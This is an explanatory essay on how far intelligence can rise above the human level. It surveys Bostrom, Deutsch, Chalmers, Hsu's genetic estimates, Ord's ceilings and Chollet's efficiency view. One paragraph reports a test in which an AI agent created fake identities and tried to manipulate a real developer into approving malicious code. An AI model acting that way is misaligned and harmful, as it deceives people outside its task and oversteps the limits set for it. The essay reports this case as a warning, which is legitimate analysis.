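# How much room there is above human intelligence, and what the answer means for how surprising advanced AI could be

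## What the question asks

Superintelligence usually means an artificial intelligence (AI) far better than people at nearly all mental work. Whether one could exist, and how far it would surpass people, depends on how much room there is above human level, meaning the distance between what the best humans can do and the best performance possible. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that would outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good expected it to build better ones and leave human intelligence far behind. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) took up Good's passage and compared the change he expected to the one that separates humans from the lower animals.

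Much about advanced AI depends on how much room there is above human intelligence. If there is little, the most capable systems will resemble people, only more numerous and much faster. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, calls something like this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) brought to a wide audience. Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which the article covered, describes millions of copies of one model, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. These systems would be disruptive, but we would know roughly what they were doing, since people have done that kind of work before. If there is a great deal of room, our experience would help us understand the systems about as little as a chimpanzee's experience helps it understand a chemistry department.

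The question also has some commercial urgency. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported in August that laboratories and investors were organising around the possibility that AI would soon improve itself, and that one start-up pursuing this had raised hundreds of millions of dollars. How far self-improvement could go depends partly on how much room there is above human intelligence.

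### Height and breadth

A mind can differ from ours in height, by being better, or in breadth, by being a different kind of mind.

The case for breadth draws heavily on *The space of minds*, a short essay from November 2025 by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Until recently, every intelligence we knew was an animal's, and Karpathy regards animals as a single point, or a small cloud, in a large space of possible minds. Natural selection shaped them under pressure to stay alive in a body, compete for status and mates, and keep track of allies and enemies. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are shaped differently. Developers first train them to imitate human text, then reward them for completing tasks, and then select among versions partly by what keeps users coming back. The hardware and the learning method differ too, but Karpathy puts most weight on the selection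 pressures because they determine where a line of minds ends up in the long run. He concedes that the separation isn't clean, since language models learned from human writing and absorbed many human traits from it.

This kind of strangeness is not evidence of superiority. Karpathy gives the example of counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", which language models became notorious for getting wrong while they managed far harder tasks. No human has that profile of ability. He explains that an animal that fails badly at any one task may die, which pushes animals towards even competence, while a language model faces no such penalty. The result is a mind unlike ours and, on that task, worse than a seven-year-old's. Neither a blunder like this nor a feat of memory proves that the whole system ranks below or above us, because each shows how its abilities differ from ours, not how capable it is overall.

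### Faster, more numerous, or better

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds, organised so that together they far outperform any thinking system that now exists. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and, in Bostrom's words, "vastly qualitatively smarter". *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, compares these to three ways of being a better baker: baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, and baking better cakes.

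Speed alone would let a mind do far more than ours can in the same time. A passage of the book reproduced in *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) describes a mind that runs a million times faster than ours and completes a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. A thousand years is about 8.8 million hours, and a millionth of that is just under nine hours. Having more minds is a less flexible advantage, because it helps only where a job splits into parts. As *Superintelligence 5* points out, a person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one.

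Many people who doubt that quality superintelligence is possible accept that the other two kinds are, because greater speed and numbers require no new discovery about minds. Bostrom (1998) observed in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* that a program with human abilities would think twice as fast on hardware twice as fast, even if nobody improved its code. Running more copies would require only more machines. But nobody knows how to make a mind twice as deep, and there is no agreed account of what that would mean.

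The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, holds this position in its purest form. In Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, he argued that a brain can run any program a computer can, given enough time and memory, so one mind's hardware can be better than another's only in speed and memory. People can add both by using machines. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes an earlier passage in which he borrows Einstein's remark, "My pencil and I are more clever than I." His position rests on universality, the claim that a mind past a certain threshold can in principle understand anything that can be understood. Someone who accepts this claim can expect machines a million times faster than people and still deny that those machines will have ideas people could never understand.

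Bostrom thinks the differences between the three forms matter less than they seem to, because a system with any one of them could eventually build the others. This assumes that a higher quality of intelligence is possible. Vinge, who called the merely fast kind "weak superhumanity", asked whether a thousand years of sped-up dog life would ever add up to a human insight. It presumably would not, but the example applies to humans only if there is a step above us like the one from dogs to humans, which is disputed.

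### Better than whom

"Superhuman" can mean better than a typical person, better than the best expert, or better than a large organisation. These standards are far apart. According to Bostrom's 1998 paper, designing a new computer chip took about 400 engineers. A machine could be a better engineer than any of them and still be unable to replace the team.

Definitions of superintelligence set different standards. Bostrom's 1998 definition requires an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. It excludes companies and the scientific community, on the grounds that they are not intellects and do many things worse than one person does. The scientific community, for example, can't hold a real-time conversation. The 2014 definitions also use the best human minds as the standard, but they allow for superintelligence in a single domain. *AI as IA* (2025) illustrates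 this with the chess computer Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could only play chess.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system roughly as able as the median human on most cognitive tasks. It adds that the first such system will already be superhuman at many of those tasks, since current models are. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) has to beat large groups of human experts at virtually everything people do or care about, so a system that excels in only one field does not count. Both definitions draw on the Legg-Hutter score, a theoretical measure of average performance over all computable tasks, but the paper uses the score loosely and proposes a more concrete test.

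Under the test, a superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and do so in less time, say a year or less. The experts get only the technology and knowledge of 2010. Without that limit, people with access to present and future technology could in theory pass any test by building a superintelligence and handing it the problem.

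This is a high bar, but a machine might meet it without producing any idea that a human expert could not. Thirty thousand experts working for ten years do 300,000 years of work. One million copies of an expert-level system, each running at ten times human speed, do ten million years of work in one year. If the problem can be divided well among the copies and is not held up by slow experiments, speed and numbers could be enough. Superintelligence in DeepMind's sense therefore would not show whether the quality of thought can go far beyond the human level.

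Some public disagreements about superintelligence arise because people measure it from different reference points. In an online discussion from April 2026, *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, the opening post argued that Amodei's country of geniuses falls well short of superintelligence. A commenter replied with Bostrom's definitions, under which anything much smarter than humans counts, regardless of what it achieves. The poster then explained that by "superintelligence" he meant a set of beliefs, including that a vast enough mind could get round obstacles that look fundamental to us. It is best to use "human level" on its own only for a typical adult's ability at a given task, and to name experts or organisations where they are meant.

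### Where a limit might lie

Hardly anyone in this debate believes that intelligence can grow for ever. The disagreement is over what would stop it, and how soon. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a mathematical study of what happens when AI systems design their successors, separates six kinds of ceiling:

- Intelligence itself has limits. A perfect reasoner would still need experiments to learn some things, would lose a game stacked heavily enough against it, and might be unable to predict chaotic systems or other agents.
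- Resources run out. Our solar system has one star of the 200 billion in the galaxy, and spreading beyond it is slow.
- A type of hardware can reach its best form. The finest possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics permits.
- So can a type of algorithm. The best possible neural network may be a poor use of the computing power it runs on.
- Training data may lack what a system needs to learn, especially knowledge that people never put into words.
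- Progress may stall before any of these, because of some flaw in the AI that began the process.

Only the first of these ceilings applies to every possible mind. A new kind of chip or a new method of learning would lift the ceilings on hardware and algorithms, though it might take decades to find. So someone can expect today's neural networks to level off around the standard of a good human expert and still think there is enormous room above us. Ord complains that people who write about runaway improvement sometimes assume, without saying so, that it would end only at the first ceiling, and then treat the result as all-knowing or perfectly rational. He thinks the improvement could stop well below that ceiling.

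Whether intelligence has a limit and whether that limit is near human level are different questions, but people often treat an answer to the first as an answer to the second. The fact that no mind can predict next year's weather day by day is a reason to think a limit exists, but not that human forecasters are close to it. Genewein and colleagues grant that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, but they think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, because several advantages of digital minds, such as exact copying and larger working memory, grow with computing power while human abilities stay the same. They are most confident about collectives of AI systems, though, which is again a claim more about the number of minds than about the quality of each one.

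The distance to the limit also varies from task to task. An attentive child can play noughts and crosses as well as any possible mind. In an interview quoted in *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, Amodei calls the ceiling in chess and Go extremely high, but doubts that extra intelligence helps in the same way in biology.

### Three ways to be surprised

How surprising advanced AI could be is a further question. People could be surprised by when a capability arrives, how large it is when it arrives, or how a system reaches its goal, and each kind of surprise can occur without the others.

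People who forecast hardware correctly have still misjudged when AI would advance. In a 1998 paper, Bostrom estimated that the fastest supercomputers would match the low-end figure for the brain's processing power, 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, between 2004 and 2008. They did, and a 2005 postscript records a machine at 2.6 times that figure, but adds that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. Vinge thought the decisive step might surprise even the researchers who took it, while they were "just tweaking some parameters".

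AI can move far beyond human intelligence in small steps, even though a large jump is the kind of surprise people most readily connect with room above us, on the thought that more room allows a larger jump. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, as summarised by Jack Clark (2025) in *Import AI 407*, assumed both that AI is not capped at the human level and that each system would improve on the last without a great jump.

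An AI can use unexpected methods without being more intelligent than humans. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that an Anthropic agent, during an unusually permissive test of its hacking skills, had created fake identities and tried to manipulate a real developer into approving malicious code. Axios, which reported the case, said that no harm was known to have followed. Any competent fraudster would recognise the method, but the case is troubling because the agent tried it on a person outside the test. Deutsch expects surprises of this sort, though he expects no higher kind of mind. He says in TNO's *David Deutsch on the development and application of AI* (2022) that nobody can specify an AGI's behaviour beforehand, because anyone who could would already have the answers it was built to find.

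### Three views

The first view is that humans are near the bottom of a long scale of intelligence. Bostrom, quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Nick Bostrom's*, calls us the "stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". The second view, which Deutsch holds in one form, is that we are either close to an upper limit or already past the last threshold that matters, so machines may outpace us without ever having thoughts we could not follow. The third view, Amodei's, is that minds well above ours may be possible, but experiments, laws and the pace of the physical world limit how much the extra intelligence can achieve.

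## The view that humans are near the bottom of a long scale

Good's argument for an ever-improving line of machines assumes there is room above human level. It doesn't establish whether anything can far surpass the cleverest person, or how many rounds of improvement are possible. Later writers who place humans near the bottom of the scale have tried to answer these questions with evidence from evolution, neurons, genes and computers.

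Some proponents of this view think the scale extends very far above humans. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reserved the word "superintelligence" for a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make a weaker claim. In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they grant that intelligence is not a single quantity and that progress may run into bottlenecks, and deny only that AI will "conveniently hit a wall close to the human capability range".

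### The first species able to start a civilisation

Bostrom's description of humans as the stupidest species that could have started a technological civilisation condenses an argument from timing:

1. A species needs some minimum of intelligence to start a technological civilisation.
2. Natural selection raised our ancestors' intelligence slowly.
3. Civilisation began soon after they passed the minimum.
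4. So we are probably not far above the minimum.

According to the passage on organism.earth, we hold our position "because we got there first", not because we are especially well suited to it. For much the same reason, the first aeroplane to fly was close to the worst one that could fly.

The third step is the weak point. People with brains about the size of ours have existed for roughly 300,000 years, but farming is only about 12,000 years old. People in the Middle East, China, New Guinea and the Americas began farming independently within several thousand years of one another, although their ancestors had been separated for far longer. Brains are unlikely to have improved in all those places at about the same time. A warmer, steadier climate and accumulated know-how explain the timing better. If so, our ancestors were intelligent enough to found cities long before they did, and we could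 be well above the minimum intelligence needed.

The delay was short, however, by the standards of evolution. Brains in our lineage roughly tripled in size over about three million years, and 300,000 years is a tenth of that time. Our species therefore had little time to evolve greater intelligence after reaching the threshold.

Culture also raises a deeper difficulty, because it may be what made us capable. The economist Robin Hanson observed that over the past 100,000 years human communities, taken as wholes, have gained roughly as much intelligence as separates a mouse from a human. Human brains changed little in that time. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answered Hanson and 25 other commentators, some of whom doubted that a machine could have the culture or the body on which human intelligence depends. He replied that the machine's builders can supply both. This is a fair reply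 to the claim that machines must fall short of us, but it does less to support Bostrom's argument. If culture accounts for most of our capability, the date of the first cities is weak evidence about the quality of individual brains.

Even if all four steps hold, they show that we are close to the minimum but not how far away the maximum is. If the range between them were narrow, a species at the bottom would also be near the top. The AI researcher Drew McDermott, a sceptic about superintelligence, conceded that it would be surprising if the least intelligence needed for civilisation were also the most that is possible. Chalmers replied that it would be surprising if the two were even close. His claim seems right, but it needs support from something other than the timing of civilisation.

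### Neurons and chips

*Plenty of Room Above Us*, a chapter of an online book, argues that features of our bodies, such as slow nerve cells and the width of the birth canal, limit human ability. Machines have neither of these limits, so the chapter concludes that they can surpass us wherever such limits hold us back, and that the human level is only "a minor pit stop" on the way up.

The physical differences between brains and computers are very large. Nerve fibres carry signals at 75 metres a second or slower, and the chapter puts a machine's advantage at about four million times. That ratio uses the speed of light, which signals in real circuits do not quite reach. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while an ordinary processor's clock ticks a few billion times, or about ten million times as often. The brain is impressively efficient, but the skull and diet limit it to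 about 1.3 litres and roughly 20 watts. A data centre can fill several buildings and draw hundreds of megawatts.

Signal speed also limits how large a mind can be before communication between its parts becomes too slow. At 75 metres a second, a nerve signal takes two milliseconds to cross a 15-centimetre brain. Light travels 600 kilometres in that time, so signals could, in principle, cross a machine the size of a small country as quickly as they cross a brain.

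The brain also has little time for long calculations. People recognise a face in about half a second, and neurons need a few milliseconds for each step, so the brain must do this in roughly a hundred successive steps. It manages by doing an enormous number of things at once. A machine can also work in parallel, and can fit hundreds of millions of successive steps into the same half second.

These ratios do not translate directly into ratios of thinking, because one neuron combines signals from thousands of others, whereas one clock tick may only add two numbers. Vinge recounts that at a 1992 workshop, some participants thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Others thought individual neurons might be so capable that computers fell short by a factor of ten billion. In a passage included in *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, Good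 had already expected computers to have a million-fold advantage in pulse rate, but concluded that an ultraintelligent machine would probably still need to be "ultraparallel".

The main objection is that a faster mind need not be a better one. Chalmers accepts this, and his 2010 argument does not count extra speed as extra intelligence, so a human mind on a faster chip would be no closer to his mouse-to-human standard. But he thinks the distinction may matter less than it seems. He says that a being that achieved in one second what hundreds of geniuses in the Manhattan Project achieved in five years would be at least as far above us as we are above dogs, even if it had only our kind of thoughts.

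Five years contain about 158 million seconds, so each mind in this example would have to run more than a hundred million times faster than ours. That speedup covers only the thinking, since the project also had to build reactors and refine uranium. The example is a good argument that speed alone could put us hopelessly behind, but it gives no reason to expect ideas that we could not follow if someone slowed them down. Size may be more relevant to whether such ideas exist, because a larger network can hold more complicated patterns at once. Our brains are about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, but nobody knows how much of the difference between the two species comes from size.

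### A human with every favourable variant

The physicist Stephen Hsu (2014), in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits*, argues that even a human brain could be far more intelligent than any that has existed, if the person had all the genetic variants that favour intelligence. He reasons that thousands of variants contribute to differences in intelligence, each with a tiny effect, that these effects roughly add up, and that nobody has ever had more than a small surplus of the favourable ones.

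To see how far, suppose there are N variants of equal effect, and that each person has probability p of carrying the unfavourable version of any one of them. The average person then carries pN unfavourable versions. The standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely people spread around that average, is √(Np(1 − p)). Someone with no unfavourable versions at all is better than average by pN of them, which in standard deviations is

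pN / √(Np(1 − p)) = √(Np / (1 − p)).

Hsu takes N to be about 10,000. If the favourable and unfavourable versions are equally common, so that p is one half, the average person carries 5,000 unfavourable ones and the standard deviation is 50. The perfect genome is then 100 standard deviations above average. IQ tests set one standard deviation at 15 points, which would put that genome at an IQ of about 1,600. In his popular Nautilus article, *Super-Intelligent Humans Are Coming*, Hsu gives the same 100 standard deviations and writes of more than 1,000 IQ points, but admits that scores may have no meaning in that range.

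The figure of 100 depends heavily on p. Hsu's data suggested that the unfavourable versions are mostly the rare ones, and his worked example sets p at 0.1. The average person then carries 1,000 of them, the standard deviation is 30, and the perfect genome is only 33 standard deviations above average. His shorter formula, √N, leaves out p for simplicity, which triples the answer. People have two copies of each variant, which multiplies the result by about 1.4, but this cancels out if upbringing and chance account for half the variation in scores, because that divides the result by the same amount.

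The value of N is uncertain too. Hsu's group compared the genomes of several thousand people and found roughly 40 extra genetic differences for each standard deviation of difference in ability, but the random noise in that comparison was larger than 40. Hsu therefore treats 10,000 as a rough upper bound. He infers that N must still be high because earlier studies failed to find variants with large effects.

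Breeders have shown that selection can take a trait far outside its original range. A wild hen lays about one egg a month, while a farm hen lays almost one a day. Hsu's best case is maize, which experimenters have bred for high and low oil content through more than 100 generations. The two strains now differ by about 32 of the original standard deviations, though neither has moved that far from where it started, because they were bred in opposite directions.

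One of two serious reasons to distrust the extrapolation to a perfect genome is that it extends a straight line far past the data. Hsu guesses that the mathematician John von Neumann was six standard deviations above average. In the worked example, he would still have carried about 820 unfavourable versions, compared with the average person's 1,000. Nobody has observed a person with 500, let alone none.

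Within the range we can observe, the line looks fairly straight. *Open Problems in Human Trait Genetics* (2021) cites a combined analysis of virtually all the twin studies published between 1958 and 2012, which favours simple addition, and notes that more complicated prediction models seldom do much better. But geneticists who look for interactions between genes often find them. Hsu explains why addition would seem to work even if genes interacted strongly. When unfavourable versions are rare, any particular pair seldom occurs in the same person. If each has a frequency of 0.1, the two occur together about one time in a hundred. Interactions therefore have little effect on the differences between existing people, but they could have a large effect on someone with a genome unlike any that exists.

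The other reason is that genes affect several traits at once. In *Heritable polygenic editing*, Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025) calculated what editing a few variants might do to common diseases and their risk factors. In their model, five edits lower "bad" cholesterol by about five standard deviations, a very large change for so few edits. But they warn that variants that help with one trait often harm another, that natural selection tends to act against extreme values, and that an embryo edited for a very large change might not survive. *Human embryo editing against disease is unsafe and unproven* (2025), a commentary in *Nature*, finds considerable risk and uncertain benefit even in the medical uses.

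Methods that stay within the natural range offer much smaller gains. *How to Make Superbabies*, an essay by enthusiasts for genetic enhancement, estimates that the best of 500 embryos would have an IQ about 12 points above its parents, which is less than one standard deviation.

Still, the case for room above human level needs only a small part of Hsu's total. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of the 100 billion or so people who have ever lived would be about 6.7 standard deviations above average. A quarter of the lower estimate, roughly eight standard deviations, would be beyond all of them. Human biology quite likely allows at least that much, because no one has ever had so many of the favourable variants at once. But a standard deviation only measures how spread out people are, so it doesn't show what a mind eight standard deviations above average could do.

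### What computing power adds

Digital minds may have a different kind of room for improvement. Genewein and colleagues, including DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, base this part of their case on six advantages that machines have over brains, all of which grow with computing power. The table below compares each advantage with what people have instead.

| Advantage | What it gives a machine | What people have |
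|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Current language models take in several books in seconds | A good reader needs hours for one book |
| Processing speed | More computing power allows longer chains of reasoning, or more of them side by side | The pace of neurons, which is fixed |
| Working memory and memorisation | Capacity grows with the hardware, and current systems can already memorise large parts of the internet | A handful of items in mind at once |
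| Independence from hardware | A program can move to a better computer, perhaps while running | One brain for life |
| Exact copying | A copy has the original's memories as well as its code | Decades to raise and train each new expert |
| Shared experience | Identical copies can pool what each has learned | Speech, writing and practice |

The argument is that machines will not stop at our level, because computing power is growing and machines gain from it in all six ways, while people gain much less. The claim that computing power is growing has had strong support. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, spending grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms make each unit of computing go three times as far. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective computing power by ten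 billion.

But computing power is an input, and nobody knows how much ability it will produce. Genewein and colleagues write that steady exponential growth in computing could lead to exponential growth in ability, the same small gain every year, or anything in between. They add that today's methods may reach their natural limits by the end of the decade.

A critic can object that most of the table concerns speed and number. A million copies of a mediocre chemist would all have the same blind spots. By pooling what they had learned, they could fill gaps in one another's knowledge, but they could not correct a mistake that their shared design led all of them to make. Pooling is also limited because, as Genewein and colleagues note, a record of what someone else did may not be enough to teach a system how to act for itself.

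Working memory most plausibly affects the quality of thinking. People can keep only a few things in mind, so they have to break a large problem into pieces and may never notice a connection between two pieces they didn't consider together. Writing things down helps, but we can still read only a little at a time. A mind that could consider a whole legal code or a cell's entire chemistry at once might find connections that we would miss however much time we had.

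The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence has argued almost the opposite, and Genewein and colleagues take him seriously. He thinks people reason well partly because they can take in and give out so little information that they have to build compact models of the world and of each other. A machine with plenty of bandwidth might never need such models, and so might never learn to build them. Genewein and colleagues reply that training on human writing already seems to pass on many of our abstractions, though they don't know if this is enough. More memory and bandwidth therefore need not bring deeper understanding. But this doesn't limit machines to our level, since their designers could restrict the flow of information wherever that helped.

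### A limit just above us

Chalmers makes the most general case. He accepts that physics and the principles of computation may impose "limits in intelligence space" in our world. But he sees "little reason to think that human cognition is close" to such a limit, and thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently come near one. He reasons that a near match would be an unlikely coincidence, because natural selection set our level of intelligence under pressures, such as hunger and childbirth, that have nothing to do with the limit physics and logic would set.

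The argument for this view rests partly on our knowing of no reason why intelligence should stop near the human level. That is strong evidence only to the extent that we would have noticed such a reason if there were one. We probably would have noticed one for speed, size and memory, because we understand signals and circuits well enough to know that nothing in physics stops a machine from exceeding a brain in all three, often by factors of millions. But we have no theory that would tell us where a limit on the quality of thought lies, so our failure to see one just above the human level is weak evidence that none exists there.

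The claim about coincidence is stronger, but evolution does sometimes reach a physical limit. A rod cell in the human eye can respond to a single photon, and no detector can respond to less light. After hundreds of millions of years of strong selection in one direction, it is not a coincidence if an organ works about as well as physics allows.

Intelligence does not look like such a case. Human-level minds are very recent, and large brains need a lot of energy and make birth more dangerous, so evolution never selected for intelligence alone. People also differ greatly in intelligence, and Hsu's survey of the evidence suggests that extra ability still helps even among the most gifted. If we had all reached a ceiling, we would expect many people to be bunched just below it. These are better reasons to expect room above us than any appeal to ignorance, although they apply most directly to limits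 on brains like ours.

Chalmers also relies on the number of possible minds. In a conversation with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*, he says that the hundred billion or so human minds so far occupy "just the tiniest corner" of the space of possible ones. This supports the claim that minds could be very different from ours, but it doesn't establish that they could be much more intelligent. The set of possible chess players is also vast, and nearly all of them would play badly. A larger space might contain more minds better than ours, but we would need to know something about how ability varies across it before expecting many of them.

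A limit on human intelligence could also be local, meaning that no small change would make us smarter but a very different design would. Chalmers thinks this unlikely because a mind can vary in so many respects, and at a local limit none of those variations could bring a gradual improvement. This would be persuasive if evolution had placed us at random. But evolution tends to accumulate small improvements until none are left, which leads to exactly this kind of limit, so the number of respects is weaker evidence than he suggests. His better reply is that engineers aren't restricted to small changes. They can work out that a quite different design would be superior and build it directly.

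Chalmers treats diminishing returns as the most serious obstacle of this kind. There might be enormous room above us that no sequence of improvements could reach. Suppose we build a machine 10% more intelligent than ourselves, it builds one 5% more intelligent than itself, and each later gain is half the one before. The sequence never ends, but the total improvement never passes about 21%. Chalmers expects better returns than this, because small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in what gets designed. His example is Alan Turing, whose designs led to the computer, while the average person's lead to nothing of the kind. But Turing built on a century of mathematical logic, and we cannot tell how much he would have achieved without it.

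## The view that humans are near a limit or past the last threshold

Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had stopped just short of a limit on intelligence. Some people think something like this did happen, but their reasons are largely unrelated, and any one of them could be right even if the others are wrong. Deutsch thinks humans passed a threshold above which there are no further kinds of mind. The AI researcher François Chollet thinks people already learn almost as efficiently as anything could. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and computer hardware, thinks the brain does about as much computing as physics allows given its size and power consumption.

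### People as universal explainers

Deutsch set out his argument in the 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, where he describes several "jumps to universality". Number systems are a simple example. Roman numerals run out of symbols, and someone has to invent a new one for each larger size of number. Ten digits and the rule that a digit's place fixes its value are enough to write every whole number there is, so no later system can write more of them. Deutsch thinks that human minds made a jump of the same sort:

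1. A universal computer can imitate anything a physical object does, given enough time and memory.
2. The brain is a universal computer, so only speed and memory limit the programs it can run.
3. People are also "universal explainers", able to create any explanation that any mind could create.
4. An AGI would be a universal explainer too, so it could differ from us only in speed and memory.

In his essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), Deutsch uses this reasoning against the worry that people might be to AGIs as insects are to people.

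The first two steps concern hardware, and they prove less than they seem to. In *Why do people think humans are stupid*, DragonGod, a forum writer, defends a view close to Deutsch's, and one commenter mentions the common rebuttal that an ant's brain may also be a universal computer. DragonGod answers that the learning software matters, not the neurons. Deutsch seems to agree, since he told Patel that an ape's brain could probably run a human intellect if someone rewired it neuron by neuron. But if apes have suitable hardware and still cannot learn physics, then our having it does not show that we can learn everything. The argument therefore depends on the third step.

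A person can also run a program without understanding what it does. Suppose some mind grasps an idea that no human can, and a person works through that mind's program with pencil and paper, one instruction at a time. The person would get the right output but still not understand the idea. A commenter in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* gives the example of a small child, who could learn every operation of Boolean logic, the basis of all computing, without knowing what a long series of them was for. Another commenter replies that Deutsch never equated computing with explaining. That is a fair defence of Deutsch, but it means that the universality of computation cannot establish the universality of explanation.

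Deutsch's direct argument for the third step is a reply to the astronomer Martin Rees, who suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch says this amounts to claiming that the world is not explicable, which he regards as an appeal to the supernatural. But something could be explicable to another kind of mind and not to ours, just as quantum theory is explicable to us and not to chimpanzees.

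Deutsch has a better argument about the burden of proof. He accepted in Patel's interview that no experiment could refute his view, but he said that anyone who calls a problem insoluble should explain why. Mathematicians can do this for some questions by proving them undecidable, meaning that no proof settles them either way. Even so, Deutsch thinks that an undecidable function in the laws of physics would limit only our predictions, and that we could still name the function, study its properties and understand the laws that contained it. His argument is a good reason not to assume that we have blind spots, but it isn't evidence that we have none.

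### From "in principle" to "in a lifetime"

Deutsch admits that when he says people can run any program, he doesn't "really mean any". We die after a few decades, and some calculations would take longer than the universe will last. He treats these as practical limits that better machines can relax, but for a person alive today they can put an explanation out of reach.

In 2016, the computer scientists Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to produce a proof far too long for anyone to read. It concerns Pythagorean triples, sets of three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, in which the squares of the first two add up to the square of the third. They proved that the numbers from 1 to 7,824 can each be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour, but that this is impossible for the numbers from 1 to 7,825. The proof filled about 200 terabytes. A person reading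 25 characters a second, without sleeping, would need about 250,000 years to finish it.

Deutsch could reply that these terabytes are a list of cases, not an explanation, and that the method that produced them fits in a short paper. The classification of the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry in algebra, is a harder case for him. About a hundred mathematicians wrote the original proof over several decades, in journal articles totaling more than ten thousand pages. People understood each part, and the parts explain things, but hardly anyone could claim to have the whole argument in mind. A mind that could hold all of it might see at once how the parts fit together, and perhaps how to prove the result without most of them.

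Deutsch would give the mathematicians more memory. A commenter on his book accepts that his own future self could come to understand anything if better hardware slowly merged with his brain, but adds that this future self couldn't explain it all to him as he is now. Read this way, universality is a claim about what people could become, and it leaves a lot of room above current human intelligence.

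Differences between people raise another problem. Patel noted that more than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, and asked if they could all learn quantum computing. Deutsch said yes, except those with brain damage. He thinks culture and what they want to learn, both of which he counts as software, hold the others back. Patel objected that identical twins raised apart have very similar IQ scores. Deutsch answered that the true cause might be something nobody has controlled for, such as how adults treat children who look alike. That is possible, but he offered no evidence, and shared genes are the simpler explanation.

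A commenter on DragonGod's post asked whether universality begins at an IQ of 70, 80 or 90. If there is a sharp threshold, it should lie at some particular level. If ability varies gradually instead, there may also be degrees of it above the smartest human. Deutsch can avoid this problem by putting the threshold below nearly everyone, but then knowing that a mind is past it tells us little about what that mind will achieve. His account of prehistory has the same implication, since he believes that our ancestors were fully creative for hundreds of thousands of years but invented almost nothing because their cultures suppressed new ideas.

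### Truths that may be closed to us

The philosopher Colin McGinn defended the opposite view in 1989. He called a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to understand that theory. His main example was the link between the brain and consciousness. He argued that introspection reveals only experiences, examining a brain reveals only neurons, and we have no third way of looking that would show us how the two connect. Deutsch's charge of supernaturalism does not apply to this view, because McGinn insisted that the connection is an ordinary fact of nature, which a different kind of mind might find easy to understand.

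The linguist Noam Chomsky reached a similar conclusion from biology. He separates problems, which we can hope to solve, from mysteries, which lie outside our abilities. A rat can learn many mazes, but not one whose solution depends on prime numbers, because it has no concept of a prime. Chomsky argues that the inborn structure that lets a species learn some things easily must keep it from learning others, and that this applies to humans too.

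Dennett answered that the comparison with animals leaves out the most important difference, which is that we can understand the questions. The rat can't understand the question about primes, whereas we can ask how brains produce consciousness. Language also lets us build new concepts out of old ones, with no obvious limit. In a 2017 paper, the philosophers Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry added that people can have a correct theory without finding it intuitive. Nobody can picture an electron as quantum mechanics describes it, but physicists use the mathematics with great success.

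These replies weaken McGinn's example more than they weaken the general claim. If there are truths we can't grasp, we may be unable even to ask about most of them. Another commenter on DragonGod's post asked what a human would observe if such truths existed. We would probably observe nothing unusual, so our failure to notice any is only weak evidence for Deutsch. The possibility that they exist doesn't give McGinn much support either.

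### A learner close to the best possible ratio

Chollet, who created a well-known set of reasoning puzzles for AI, thinks there is a limit to how well a mind can learn and that humans are already close to it. In a social-media post, he called intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", and complained that people imagine it as a quantity without a ceiling, like height, and so expect future AI to have an IQ of 10,000. He compared improving intelligence to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, because once the ball is nearly round, further polishing makes little difference. Alex Towell quotes the post in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* and calls it "mostly wrong".

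The definition behind the post comes from Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which treats intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. As a set of reader's notes, *Chollet general intelligence test*, explains, the measure compares how hard it is to generalise to a task with what the learner already had to go on. Leaving out the weights that the full formula gives to different tasks, it is

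intelligence ≈ generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience),

averaged over many tasks. Of two systems that reach the same skill from the same starting knowledge, the one that needed fewer examples is the more intelligent.

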